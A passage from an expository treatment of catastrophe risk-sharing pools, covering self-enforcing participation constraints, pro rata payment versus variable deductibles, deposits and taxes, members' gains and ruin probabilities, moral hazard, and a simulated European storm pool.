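If the only penalty for refusing to pay is expulsion, a member compares this year's call with the value of belonging to the pool in later years. Kimball (1988), in *Farmers' Cooperatives as Behavior Towards Risk*, asked whether farmers could share risk on this basis. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity Without Commitment*, worked out the best arrangement that two self-interested households with independent incomes could sustain. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, proved that an arrangement between two people survives without enforcement if and only if, whatever has happened so far, each does at least as well by paying as by leaving for good.

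That requirement is the *participation constraint*. For a pool whose rule and risks stay the same every year, it can be written as

v(T) − v(X) ≤ β/(1 − β) × (E[v(X′)] − E[v(T′)]).

T is the member's call this year and X is its loss. T′ and X′ are the call and the loss in a future year. The left side is the disutility the member avoids this year by refusing to pay, and the bracket on the right is how much the pool lowers the member's expected disutility each year. β measures the member's patience. If β is 0.95, disutility next year counts 95 percent as much as the same disutility now, and the gains from all future years add up to 0.95/0.05, or 19, times the gain from one year.

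A member whose own loss is larger than its call always pays, because the left side of the constraint is negative. The constraint matters for members with small losses. The table shows the largest call, in millions, that an undamaged town among the ten would pay to stay in the pool, assuming disutility e^x (x in hundreds of millions) and independent losses of 100 million.

| Patience (β) | Each town has a loss one year in 10 | One year in 100 | One year in 1,000 |
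|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 77 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 0.98 | Any possible call | 28 | 3 |

With β at 0.95 and a loss every ten years on average, an undamaged town would help even if seven others needed repairs. If losses come once a century, it would pay its 10 million share for one damaged town but not 20 million for two. The loss is the same size in both cases, but in the second the town expects to need the pool much less often.

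Kocherlakota gives a small example in which full sharing fails. Each year, one of two people receives an income of 1 and the other receives nothing, with equal chances. Their utility is the square root of what they consume, and their discount factor, β, is 0.5. Splitting the income every year is worth 1.41 to each of them. Someone who has just received the 1 can keep it and live on their own income afterwards, which is worth 1.5. Both would keep to an even split only if β were at least 0.59.

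Some sharing is still possible. At a β of 0.5, the constraint allows the lucky person to give away 0.36 each year instead of 0.5. Kocherlakota shows that greater patience and greater risk aversion make full sharing easier to sustain. Riskier incomes also help, provided the best possible income stays the same, because life outside the arrangement gets worse while the greatest temptation to leave does not grow.

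Members can sometimes do better than a fixed transfer. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (1997), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, let each payment depend on earlier ones. A household that gives a lot this year can then expect better treatment later, so the help resembles a loan that the lender sometimes forgives. They tested this model on incomes and consumption in three villages in southern India between 1975 and 1984. Models in which households could walk away fitted the data better than full sharing in all three villages. The version with repayment fitted better than the version with fixed rules in two of them, though in one of those it implied implausibly impatient households. It also predicted more sharing than the villagers achieved.

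### Why rare disasters are the hardest case

Village households face bad harvests and illness again and again. Mahul argues that catastrophes differ from more routine risks in both the size of the bill and the value of staying in the pool. With fire or car insurance, members expect to need the pool throughout their lives, and any extra bill is small. After a catastrophe, the bill can be enormous. Annual claims on Californian earthquake policies ranged from nothing to 2,273 percent of premiums between 1971 and 1994. Mahul also assumes that a second disaster is very unlikely soon after the first, so membership is worth almost nothing when the bill is largest.

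Mahul considers that last assumption plausible for earthquakes but not for terrorism, where one attack may be a sign of more to come. He also assumes that members know the true probability, but people who had underestimated the danger might value the pool more after a disaster.

But the problem can arise even when members do not feel safe. Suppose that every year, regardless of past storms, there is a one percent chance of a storm that damages eight of the ten towns, picked at random. With β at 0.95, each of the two undamaged towns would pay at most 2.8 million to stay in the pool, but the pool asks each for 80 million. They would pay in full only if β were above 0.998.

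Expulsion is also a weaker threat when several members can leave together. Bold's *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* criticizes the standard theory for assuming that a whole group can agree on how to share risk but a breakaway part of it cannot. In a year when two of the ten towns with independent once-in-ten-years losses have damage, each of the other eight would rather pay its 20 million than be expelled alone. But if the eight can leave and form a new pool, they lose very little, and none would pay more than about 2.5 million to keep the other two in the pool.

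The new pool could split in the same way, so its members have some reason to hesitate. *Contract Design in Insurance Groups* (Bold and Dercon, 2009) credits Genicot and Ray with the insight that the threat of such splits can explain why people form many small insurance groups instead of one large one. Small groups may hold together better but spread risk less widely.

### Six members and a fund of 60

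If some members will refuse to pay, the pool has to decide how to divide the money it has. Mahul illustrates the choice with six members who each start with wealth of 100 and pay a premium of 10 in advance. Because of the premium, this is not pure sharing, but the fund is small. A disaster then causes losses of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, a total of 270, and the pool has 60 to cover them.

If everyone pays, the pool covers all losses and calls for another 35 from each member. Each has then contributed 45, the average loss, and ends with 55. The calls add up to 210, but members don't have to hand over most of that money because the pool can deduct each call from the member's claim. Only A and B, with losses of 20 and 30, have claims smaller than the call, so they owe the differences of 15 and 5.

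Mahul assumes that A and B refuse. More generally, he supposes that members will accept a smaller payment, even of zero, but won't put in any more money. The pool can then use pro rata payment, which gives each member 60/270, or 22.2 percent, of its loss. Or it can set a deductible, D, after the event:

payment_i = max(X_i − D, 0), with D chosen so that the payments add up to the fund.

With D at 30, the pool would need 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100, which is too much. With D at 40, it would need 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. Mahul calls D a *variable deductible* because it depends on everyone's losses and nobody knows it in advance.

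| Member | Loss | Final wealth, full calls | Final wealth, pro rata | Final wealth, deductible of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 | 74.44 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 55 | 66.67 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 58.89 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 55 | 51.11 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 55 | 43.33 | 50 |
| F | 70 | 55 | 35.56 | 50 |

The six members have a total of 330 in every case. Pro rata payment gives money to A, who already has the most, and leaves F with less than half of A's wealth. The deductible directs the fund to the members with the least and leaves C, D, E and F with equal wealth, as Borch's condition requires for identical members who share fully. A and B remain better off only because the pool can't make them contribute.

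Mahul measures the loss from refusal by comparing the six members' total utility with the total under full calls. Utility is w^(1−r)/(1−r), or the logarithm of w when r is 1, where w is final wealth and a higher r means more aversion to risk. His percentages refer to utility and grow very quickly with r, so the last two columns convert them into money by showing the wealth that would give the same total utility if each of the six members had it. With full calls, this wealth is 55.

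| Risk aversion (r) | Utility lost, pro rata | Utility lost, deductible | Equivalent wealth, pro rata | Equivalent wealth, deductible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77% | 0.22% | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 6.50% | 1.71% | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 46.19% | 9.66% | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| 8 | 386.16% | 42.01% | 43.9 | 52.3 |

In money, the deductible avoids roughly three quarters of the harm that refusal causes under pro rata payment.

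The deductible also equalizes wealth at a lower premium than pro rata payment does. If every member paid 25 in advance, the deductible would fall to 20, the smallest loss. Nobody would then owe anything beyond the premium, and all six would end with 55. Pro rata payment reaches that result only with a premium of 45, enough to pay every claim in full. The deductible also requires less government aid. With the premium at 10, leaving all six with equal wealth would take aid of 90 under the deductible and 210 under pro rata payment.

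### Why pools pay pro rata anyway

Before the disaster, six members who were equally likely to suffer each loss would all choose the deductible. Afterwards, a majority (A, B, C and D) would be better off with pro rata payment. C would lose the most from the deductible, ending with 50 instead of 58.89. A pool that had promised a variable deductible would have to explain to several members why they were getting nothing after paying premiums and suffering damage.

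Mahul's result also relies on the members being alike. When all six start with 100, the one with the largest loss is also the poorest afterwards. In a real pool, the owner of the largest house may have the largest loss. With a variable deductible, the pool would then pay for part of that loss before it paid anything to a family that had lost a small home and everything else it owned.

The choice of rule also affects how members present their claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) reviews the theory of dividing too little money among claimants. In that literature, Mahul's deductible is known as the constrained equal losses rule, and pro rata payment is the rule most used in practice. Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that, given a few basic requirements, pro rata payment is the only rule under which claimants can't gain by merging or splitting their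 claims.

The deductible fails this test. If A and B file a joint claim for 50, the deductible rises to 42.5 and they receive 7.5 together instead of nothing. Under pro rata payment, they would receive 11.1 together whether they claimed jointly or separately. The deductible does discourage splitting a claim, since F would bear it twice. With two claims of 35, F would receive 6 instead of 30.

Exaggeration is a greater danger. If F claims 80 instead of 70, its payment rises by 6.7 under the deductible but by only 1.6 under pro rata payment. But Zumer and colleagues show that neither rule can guarantee accurate claims from three or more people once honest claimants must spend anything to prove their losses. The rule they find best, which is related to one in the Talmud, works for N claimants only if proving an honest claim costs no more than 1/N of its value. For a thousand households, that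 limit is 0.1 percent of the claim, much less than a damage inspection usually costs.

Pro rata payment is also simpler to carry out, because a pool can start paying once it has a cautious estimate of the total loss. Setting the deductible requires knowing how the losses are spread among members, and a late claim can change who is entitled to payment. After an earthquake like Northridge, where loss estimates rose for a year and a half, members with moderate damage might wait that long to learn whether they would be paid.

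Pro rata payment remains inefficient despite these objections. A pool could gain a lot from the deductible if its members are similar and their damage is easy to verify, as with regions whose public buildings are independently surveyed. The case for the deductible is much weaker in a large pool of unequal households.

### Collecting the money in advance

A pool can discourage members from refusing to pay by taking a deposit in advance. Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow*, models an insurance platform that locks away part of each person's guaranteed income before anyone knows who will have a good year. A person who then refuses to contribute loses the locked money. Any such deposit improves risk sharing when refusal is the obstacle, and a large enough one makes full insurance possible. The deposit does not help when people can hide their income, because it is the same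 whatever they report. Similarly, a disaster pool that took deposits would still have to inspect the damage.

The deposit can be smaller than the call because a member who refuses to pay also loses its place in the pool. For the ten towns with independent losses every ten years and β at 0.95, a refundable deposit of about 25.5 million per town would secure even the largest call on an undamaged town, 90 million. For the storm that comes once a century and damages eight towns, the deposit would have to be about 79 million to secure a call of 80 million. Where refusal is most likely, the towns would therefore have to pay most of the call in advance and leave that money untouched for decades.

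Members who gain less from the pool need to pay larger deposits, though they may also be the least willing to pay them. *Using Ex Ante Payments in Self-Enforcing Risk-Sharing Contracts* finds that, for two risk-averse partners, the best advance payment is larger for the one who expects to benefit less.

Funeral societies in rural Ethiopia provide some evidence on advance payment. Bold and Dercon surveyed 78 of them in six villages. Members of 41 societies paid mainly when someone died, an average of 3.67 birr per funeral. The other 37 societies collected about 2.35 birr a month and held savings.

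| | Pay at the funeral | Pay in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of members | 60 | 117 |
| Average savings (birr) | 435 | 3,488 |
| Average payment when a member or spouse dies (birr) | 144 | 277 |

Households in the societies with savings kept up their consumption after a death in the family, while households in the other societies cut theirs significantly. The savings may not explain the whole difference, since societies whose members trusted one another more were also more likely to save. Bold and Dercon found similar results after allowing for this selection. Still, deaths in different households are mostly independent and fairly common, so the societies had a much easier task than a catastrophe pool.

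Their model also suggests why many groups do without savings. A common fund requires more discipline than collecting money after a funeral, and members must trust whoever holds it. Mutual insurers usually combine the two methods. According to *Risk-sharing with self-insurance* (Barigozzi, Bourlès and colleagues, 2011), these insurers take an initial contribution, call for more if claims exceed it, and tend to keep any surplus as reserves instead of returning it.

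### Taxes, compulsory membership and bundled risks

A government can collect calls as taxes and penalise those who don't pay. Ligon and colleagues include such penalties in the participation constraint, where they count in the same way as the value of future membership. If the penalties are high enough, full sharing is possible however impatient the members are. For the once-a-century storm, a fine of 79 million would have the same effect as the deposit, without any town having to set money aside. The fine works only if the authority can collect it. A state can usually collect from households and often from towns, but when the members are sovereign states, there may be nobody to collect the fine.

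Taxation does not help when members have run out of money. It can spread a call over several years, but the victims need to rebuild now, so someone must lend the pool the money it has not yet collected.

Compulsory membership stops people from cancelling to avoid a call, and stops those without damage from leaving to start their own pool. But it also means the pool cannot expel members who refuse to pay, so it needs fines or some other way to collect. Otherwise, members could refuse every call and still claim after the next disaster.

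Mahul suggests covering rare and frequent risks in one contract, so that a member who refuses to pay a call after an earthquake also loses protection against ordinary losses. Suppose the towns in the example share independent losses that strike each town once every ten years, as well as the once-a-century storm. With β at 0.95, an undamaged town would pay up to 79.6 million after the storm, compared with 2.8 million if the pool covered only storms. A deposit of 1 million would be enough to secure the full 80 million.

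The bundle is less effective if members can find cover for ordinary losses elsewhere. If the two undamaged towns could leave together and share their future losses with each other, neither would pay more than about 39 million to stay. If a commercial insurer sold them cover for ordinary losses at close to a fair price, they would have even less reason to pay. A pool that competes with ordinary insurers therefore needs deposits or a power to tax.

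## Which members gain and which lose by joining

If all members bring the same risk and their losses have a finite mean, equal sharing harms none of them as long as everyone pays, though some members refuse to pay after a disaster. If their risks differ, a pool can leave a member worse off, even under the rule that is both actuarially fair and Pareto-optimal, so that member may have good reason never to join.

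### How a fair rule can harm a member

Suppose member A loses exactly 1 every year, while member B loses either 0 or 2 with equal chances. Both have an expected loss of 1 and the same risk tolerance, with disutility e^x, so the fair and efficient rule splits every total equally. Each pays 0.5 when B loses 0 and 1.5 when B loses 2. The table shows their expected disutility.

| | Alone | Equal split | Equal split, and B pays A 0.2 a year |
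|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.72 | 3.07 | 2.51 |
| B | 4.19 | 3.07 | 3.74 |

A still pays 1 on average, but A's cost was certain before joining and now varies. Joining is as bad for A as a certain cost of 1.12. For B, the equivalent certain cost falls from 1.43 to 1.12. Under actuarial fairness, members pay for the average loss they bring to the pool but not for the uncertainty they bring.

A fixed payment from B to A can make both better off. A needs at least 0.12 a year to gain from joining, and B gains as long as it pays less than 0.31. The arrangement remains Pareto-optimal, because a fixed payment is equivalent to choosing different weights, but it is no longer actuarially fair. With a payment of 0.2, for example, A's average cost is 0.8 and B's is 1.2.

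The conditional mean rule would not harm A, but it would not help B either, because each member would pay its own loss.

Niakh and colleagues remark that their fair and efficient rule makes a pool internally stable, meaning that no member would do better by leaving on its own. They say this holds if members are risk-averse, have quasi-concave utility functions and satisfy individual rationality. A and B meet the first two conditions. But individual rationality normally means that each member does at least as well inside the pool as outside it, which is almost the same as stability. Fairness and efficiency do not guarantee individual rationality, so a pool has to check it for each member. Niakh and colleagues add that administrative or political costs of taking part could also keep some regions out.

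The harm is smaller when a member joins many independent risks. Suppose nine of the ten towns each have a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 million euros a year, and the tenth loses exactly 10 million every year. With disutility e^x (x in hundreds of millions), an equal split is as bad for the steady town as a certain loss of 10.4 million. For each of the other nine, the equivalent certain loss falls from 15.9 million to 10.4 million. They could compensate the steady town by each paying it about 50,000 euros a year.

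If a storm damages either all nine towns or none, the steady town's equivalent cost rises to 14.6 million, and each of the others gains only 1.2 million. Compensation would then cost each of them about 500,000 euros a year, roughly 40 percent of its gain.

### Why a safer region may stay out

Charpentier and Le Maux illustrate the problem with three equally populous regions. Each loses an average of 50 per inhabitant over two years, but the losses are distributed differently in each region.

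| | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 5 | 95 | 2,025 |
| Region 2 | 65 | 35 | 225 |
| Region 3 | 35 | 65 | 225 |
| Regions 1 and 2 pooled | 35 | 65 | 225 |
| Regions 1 and 3 pooled | 20 | 80 | 900 |

Region 1 would gain from pooling with either neighbour. Region 2 could pool with region 1 without making its own costs more variable, because region 2's bad year is region 1's good year. Region 3 has its bad year when region 1 does, so pooling with region 1 would quadruple the variance of region 3's costs.

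In a two-region game, each region decides whether to buy insurance. If both do, they share one insurer and its capital, so a catastrophe in one region can leave claims in the other unpaid. Correlation within a region affects how many of its inhabitants suffer losses at once, and correlation between the regions affects how often their catastrophes coincide.

A rise in any of these correlations lowers the maximum either region will pay for shared insurance. A higher premium in one region raises what the other will pay, because the extra money also backs the other region's claims. If only region 1's losses become more correlated, region 1 is willing to pay more for shared insurance than for a separate policy, while region 2 is willing to pay less. Region 2 then refuses to join unless its premium falls.

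An example with two large regions of equal size illustrates the amounts involved. As in the one-region example, each inhabitant may lose 1,000, the premium is 200 and the insurer's owners supply 50 per policy. In a catastrophe year, 69 percent of inhabitants in the riskier region (δ = 0.9) and 19 percent in the safer one (δ = 0.5) make a claim.

With its own insurer, the safer region would always receive full payment. A shared insurer would default whenever the riskier region had a catastrophe, and victims in both regions would receive only 57 to 64 percent of their claims. The table shows, for each arrangement, the certain cost per inhabitant that would be equally bad, assuming disutility e^(2x) with x in thousands.

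| Arrangement | Riskier region | Safer region |
|---|---|---|
| Separate insurers | 243 | 200 |
| Shared insurer, independent catastrophes | 218 | 203 |
| Shared insurer, catastrophes always coincide | 223 | 206 |
| Shared insurer, independent catastrophes, equal calls to cover any shortfall | 208 | 208 |

When catastrophes are independent, the safer region loses 3 by sharing an insurer and the riskier region gains 24. Charging premiums of 195 in the safer region and 205 in the riskier one would leave the insurer with the same funds and make both regions better off than with separate insurers. Charpentier and Le Maux recommend this kind of pricing, which reflects how correlated a region's losses are as well as their expected size.

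They also extend to two regions their result that risk-averse policyholders prefer insurance with a guarantee. This result does not hold for the safer region when calls are equal. If only the riskier region has a catastrophe, unpaid claims cost an inhabitant of the safer region 35 on average without the guarantee, whereas with it the inhabitant pays a call of 142.

Charpentier and Le Maux's statistical test of the model is a simulation that uses no data on actual losses. They examined how pooling changes the chance that the share of people making claims reaches the level of a regional catastrophe. For two identical regions with independent catastrophes, pooling lowered that chance. When one region was riskier than the other, pooling raised the chance for the safer region and lowered it for the riskier one.

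The simulation also suggested that pooling two identical regions raises the chance if their catastrophes always coincide. The two regions behave like one larger region, in which the share of claims stays closer to its average for a catastrophe year. This makes the share more likely to exceed a level just below that average but less likely to exceed one just above it. The effect comes from the simulation's small populations, and pooling would change almost nothing in large regions. Charpentier and Le Maux simulated policyholders' utility only for a single region, so they did not directly test willingness to join.

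Candice Miller, who represented Michigan in the US Congress, raised a similar objection to the federal flood insurance programme. She proposed bills to end it in 2011 and 2013, arguing that participants in states such as Michigan were paying costs incurred elsewhere.

### When a member's own reserve runs out

A member may also want to know whether joining makes it more likely to run out of money, an event that actuaries call *ruin*. Denuit, Flores-Contró and Robert (2026), in *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance*, study this for small community schemes. Member i starts with a reserve of κ_i and pays contributions into its own account at a constant rate, c_i. At time t, the account holds

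κ_i + c_i × t − (claims paid so far).

A member is ruined if this balance ever falls below zero. Claims arrive at random and independently, and each member's contributions exceed its expected claims by the same percentage. On its own, a member pays only its own claims. In the pool, member i immediately pays a fixed fraction, s_ij, of every claim that member j makes. Unlike pure risk sharing, this arrangement requires regular contributions, but the members divide claims in much the same way.

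Denuit and colleagues prove that joining never raises any member's probability of eventual ruin if four conditions hold:

- the members' shares of each claim add up to the whole claim;
- the rule is actuarially fair;
- no member's share of another's average claim exceeds its own average claim, so s_ij × b_j ≤ b_i, where b_i is member i's average claim;
- the members' claims follow the same distribution apart from their scale.

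Under these conditions, members pay more often but their total costs vary less. In one example, three members average 2, 1 and 3 claims per period, with average claim sizes of 2, 0.5 and 1. Claim sizes are exponentially distributed, contributions are 40 percent above expected claims, and members share every claim in proportion to their expected costs. If each member starts with a reserve of five times its own average claim size, each has a 17 percent chance of eventual ruin outside the pool. In the pool, their chances are 2.2, 0.07 and 7 percent, respectively.

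The fourth condition fails in another example. Three members make claims equally often, but member 1's claims are usually small and occasionally enormous. Denuit and colleagues compare proportional shares with an alternative rule under which member 3 pays 90 percent of member 1's claims. Both rules are actuarially fair. The table shows how they change the variance of each member's costs per period.

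| Member | Average claim | Variance alone | Variance, proportional shares | Variance, alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 16.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 14.6 |

Pooling lowers member 1's probability of ruin under both rules. Proportional shares harm members 2 and 3, while the alternative rule harms only member 3. The harm occurs when these members have larger reserves, which would cover their own claims but not their shares of member 1's largest ones. When they have very little in reserve, even members 2 and 3 benefit from pooling, because their own ordinary claims could easily ruin them.

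Breaking the third condition can also harm a member, even if all claim size distributions have the same shape. Suppose three members each have expected claims of 20 per period, but the first makes 2 large claims, the second makes 5 medium ones and the third makes 40 small ones. An equal split is fair, but the third member's own claims average 0.5, while it pays an average of 3.3 towards each of the first member's claims. If claim sizes are exponential, joining raises the variance of the third member's costs from 20 to 64 and increases its probability of ruin.

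Denuit and colleagues extend their result to disasters that strike every member at once. The protection still holds if the rule leaves each member's exposure to those disasters unchanged, so that sharing reduces only the risk from members' separate losses. If the rule shifts part of the loss from a common disaster onto a member, that member's probability of ruin may rise.

### Ruin in large pools

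In *Conditional mean risk sharing of losses at occurrence time*, Denuit and Robert (2023) divide each claim among the members according to the probability that a claim of that size came from each of them. In the three-member example, member 1 would therefore pay almost all of the enormous claims. They prove that, for independent claims, this rule never raises any member's probability of eventual ruin, even if members' claims differ in shape.

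Joining a pool does not change the chance of eventual ruin for a member with no reserve. If contributions are 40 percent above expected claims, that chance is 71 percent with or without the pool. The member's chance of ruin by any given date is at least as high in the pool, because it starts paying for other members' claims before its contributions have built up. In Denuit and Robert's numerical example, pooling also raised the risk of early ruin for members with small reserves.

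Large pools can make ruin very unlikely. Suppose all members' claims follow the same exponential distribution, and each member contributes 40 percent more than their expected claims and starts with a reserve of half an average claim. Each member's chance of eventual ruin is 62 percent alone, 17 percent in a pool of ten and 0.06 percent in a pool of fifty. Denuit and Robert prove that this probability falls exponentially as the number of members grows, provided the claims are independent and light-tailed. Disaster losses often don't meet these conditions. Over a fixed period, the probability of ruin can rise as a small pool grows and fall only once the pool is large enough.

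### Less reason to prevent damage

Sharing can also increase the total loss, because members who bear little of their own damage may stop taking precautions. The usual remedy is to make each member keep part of its own loss. If a member keeps a fraction r of its loss and all n members split the rest equally, its *effective share* of its own loss is r + (1 − r)/n.

Suppose each of ten towns has a one-in-five chance of losing 100 million euros, independently of the others. A town that bears a loss of x hundred million euros has disutility e^x. Precautions would halve the chance of a loss but add 0.05 to the town's disutility, and the pool cannot observe whether a town takes them.

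| Arrangement | Do towns take precautions? | Equivalent certain cost per town, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| No pool | Yes | 20.0 |
| Equal split of all losses | No | 20.8 |
| Each town keeps 32% of its own loss | Yes | 15.3 |

Full sharing makes all ten towns worse off than having no pool, while partial sharing makes them all better off.

von Bieberstein, Feess and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard, Risk Sharing, and the Optimal Pool Size*, asked whether this problem limits how large a pool should be. They found that, for most common utility functions, the effective share needed to maintain precautions rises with the number of members. A larger pool makes very bad years less likely, so members have a little less to fear from a loss of their own.

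In the towns' example, the required effective share rises only from 38.2 percent in a pool of three to 38.5 percent in a very large one. But the part that each town must keep directly rises from 7 to 38.5 percent, because a town in a large pool pays almost nothing towards its own loss through its calls.

Even so, von Bieberstein and colleagues prove that every member gains from a larger pool if it adjusts this part correctly. To make precautions just worthwhile, a loss must lower a member's expected utility by a fixed amount, which depends only on the cost and effect of the precautions. With that difference fixed, better diversification raises expected utility equally for members with and without a loss. They also show that partial sharing is best when members can vary their effort continuously.

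The proof assumes identical members, independent losses, enforceable contracts and no administrative costs. In practice, the cost of inspecting damage and collecting payments from members could limit a pool's size.

### Hidden differences in risk

An equal split favours members with higher risks. Suppose two towns each face an independent loss of 100 million euros, with a yearly chance of 10 percent for one and 20 percent for the other. The table gives their equivalent certain costs in millions of euros, using the same disutility function.

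| Town's chance of a loss | Alone | Equal split | Shares of one third and two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| 20% | 29.5 | 18.5 | 26.4 |

The safer town would reject an equal split, but both towns gain if their shares are proportional to their expected losses. The riskier town would still prefer an equal split, so it has reason to claim that its risk is only 10 percent.

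*Risk-sharing Contracts with Asymmetric Information* (Bourlès and Henriet, 2011) models two equally risk-averse members, each with either a low or a high risk of damage. If both know the risks, a low-risk member accepts an equal split of their combined wealth when they are strongly risk-averse and the difference in risk is small. In the example above, a town with a 10 percent risk would accept an equal split with a partner whose risk is at most 15.5 percent. If the partner's risk were higher, the town would demand more than half.

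A low-risk member can find an equal split easier to accept when its partner's risk is hidden, because the partner might also be low-risk. If half of the possible partners have a 10 percent risk, the town would accept an equal split as long as the other half's risk is no higher than 21 percent.

Bourlès and Henriet show that when the difference is larger, the best contract can no longer share risk fully. If both members declare a low risk and only one suffers damage, the victim must bear more than half of the loss. This discourages high-risk members from lying, because they are more likely to be the victim. The contract breaks the mutuality principle, since a member's cost depends on who suffered the damage as well as on the total loss. For a broad class of utility functions, low-risk members bear the entire cost of the hidden information.

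Making members keep part of their own losses can therefore discourage false declarations as well as carelessness. A pool that can measure risk directly may not need members' declarations to set fair shares. Charpentier and Le Maux consider this realistic for natural catastrophes, because insurers with predictive models may know more about the danger in an area than the people who live there.

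## Expected disutility compared across four arrangements

When members are identical, damage is easy to verify and everyone pays, the choice between insurance and sharing depends mostly on price and capital. Suppose ten such members each have disutility e^x from a loss of x. In an ordinary year (probability 0.9), one of them loses 3. In a disaster year (probability 0.1), six lose 3 each. All are equally likely to be victims, so each has a 15 percent chance of a loss and an expected loss of 0.45.

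An insurer with a 30 percent loading charges each member 0.585. The premiums bring in 5.85 and the owners add 3, so the insurer has capital of 8.85. In an ordinary year, it pays the single claim of 3 in full. In a disaster year, claims total 18 and it pays 49 percent of each, leaving every victim with an uncovered loss of 1.525. The table compares the four arrangements, along with an insurer that charges the same premium but has enough capital never to default.

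| Arrangement | Average cost | Disutility, ordinary year | Disutility, disaster year | Expected disutility | Equivalent certain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 0.450 | 2.91 | 12.45 | 3.86 | 1.351 |
| Insurance | 0.677 | 1.79 | 5.67 | 2.18 | 0.780 |
| Pure sharing | 0.450 | 1.35 | 6.05 | 1.82 | 0.599 |
| Combined scheme | 0.677 | 1.79 | 4.48 | 2.06 | 0.724 |
| Insurer that never defaults | 0.585 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.585 |

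Pure sharing has the lowest expected disutility of the four arrangements because its average cost is low, even though it leaves members with more risk than insurance does. The equivalent certain cost exceeds the average cost by about 0.15 under pure sharing, 0.10 under insurance and 0.05 under the combined scheme. Pure sharing has a higher disutility than either arrangement with an insurer in a disaster year, but a lower one in ordinary years, which are nine times as common.

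The combined scheme beats insurance because it spreads the same average cost more evenly, as Charpentier and Le Maux proved. It also removes the risk of default if everyone pays their calls. With insurance alone, the insurer defaults in one year in ten, and 40 percent of all claims arise in those years.

### How capital and price change the ranking

To guarantee full payment, the insurer's owners would have to supply 12.15 instead of 3. Members would then prefer insurance to pure sharing, but only slightly. Pure sharing is as bad for them as paying 0.599 for certain, which is 33 percent more than the expected loss. An insurer that never defaults is therefore better only if its loading is below 33 percent.

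That break-even loading depends on how large and how correlated the losses are. If each loss were 0.3 instead of 3, the loading would be about 2 percent. If the disaster struck all ten members instead of six, it would be 105 percent, because sharing would not reduce anyone's loss in a disaster year.

At a premium of 0.585, the owners would need to supply about 10.9 before insurance became better than pure sharing. The insurer could then pay 93 percent of the claims in a disaster year.

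The weaker insurer charges as much as one that always pays claims, so its owners earn an average profit of about 75 percent a year on the 3 they put at risk. The owners of the fully funded insurer earn 11 percent.

Suppose the weaker insurer's owners accepted 11 percent and returned the rest of the surplus in ordinary years, as in the contracts that Coculescu and Delbaen propose. Each member would get back 0.21 of the premium. Expected disutility would fall from 2.18 to 1.87 under insurance and from 2.06 to 1.75 under the combined scheme. The combined scheme would then be better than both pure sharing and the fully funded insurer.

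### 212 regions and 100,000 storms

Niakh and colleagues compared the four arrangements in a simulation of storms over western and northern Europe, including the United Kingdom. They used 212 regions from the European Union's statistical classification and measured each region's wealth as the logarithm of its gross domestic product (GDP) in millions of euros. The simulated storms all follow the same line across the map but vary in strength.

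The share of wealth that region i loses is drawn from a beta distribution, which takes values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are

0.1/(d_i + 0.3) and 0.5,

where d_i is the distance from the region's centre to the storm's line. For a region centred on the line, these parameters make damage tend towards the extremes. It loses 40 percent of its wealth on average, but it has about a one-in-three chance of losing less than a tenth and a 15 percent chance of losing more than nine tenths. Average damage falls with distance from the line.

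Niakh and colleagues linked the regions' losses with a Gaussian copula. This method draws correlated normal variables, one per region, and converts each into a damage share that follows that region's beta distribution. The correlation between two regions is 1 minus the normalised distance between them, so neighbours tend to suffer heavy damage in the same storms.

The insurer adds a 30 percent loading and collects about 465 million euros in premiums, which implies an average total loss of about 358 million. Its capital is 1,000 million including the premiums, so its owners supply about 535 million. The 1,000 million is enough to pay every claim in full in about 81 percent of the simulated storms, and the insurer pays pro rata in the rest. Every region has disutility e^x, and the algorithm described earlier sets the calls.

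Niakh and colleagues sorted the storms by total loss and mapped how each region's disutility differed between arrangements:

- **Mild cases, with losses below 465 million.** Insurance left regions worse off than no cover, because they had paid premiums based on average damage. Pure sharing also harmed some of the riskier regions, whose calls reflect their expected losses even when a storm misses them. But the overall harm was smaller, since the calls add up only to the actual damage.
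- **Middling cases, with losses between 465 and 1,000 million.** As losses grew, the comparison reversed in favour of insurance over no cover. The combined scheme was identical to insurance, because the insurer could still pay every claim.
- **Default cases, with losses above 1,000 million.** Pure sharing was better than no cover, and the combined scheme improved on insurance by sharing the losses that the insurer left unpaid.

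Among the ten members, insurance is better than no cover even in an ordinary year, when total losses are also below the premiums. The simulation differs because its high-risk regions pay such high premiums. A region centred on the storm's line pays 52 percent of its wealth, so it would have been better off uninsured after any storm that destroys less than that. Niakh and colleagues conclude that such regions are more inclined to join a sharing scheme because insurance costs them so much in good years.

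They also followed a single storm that struck the Atlantic coast of France, the Channel and parts of the North Sea. Some regions near the usual path had no damage but still had to pay, because their shares depended on expected losses. The damaged regions received help but bore part of the cost themselves.

### Weaknesses of the simulation

Niakh and colleagues describe the simulation as a toy example meant to show that their method can handle many regions with correlated losses. It does show this, but several of its assumptions make it a poor guide to which arrangement is best.

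Niakh and colleagues measure a region's wealth as the natural logarithm of its GDP in millions of euros. A region with a GDP of 50 billion euros has a wealth of 10.8, and a region with ten times the GDP has a wealth of 13.1, only 21 percent more. The losses are therefore not real amounts in euros, although the paper labels them as millions of euros. If a typical region has a GDP of 50 billion euros, the total wealth of all 212 regions is only about 2,300 million on this scale.

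Because a region's wealth is the natural log of its GDP in millions and the disutility of a loss x is e^x, a region that loses everything has a disutility equal to its GDP in millions. For the region with a GDP of 50 billion, the possible losses compare as follows.

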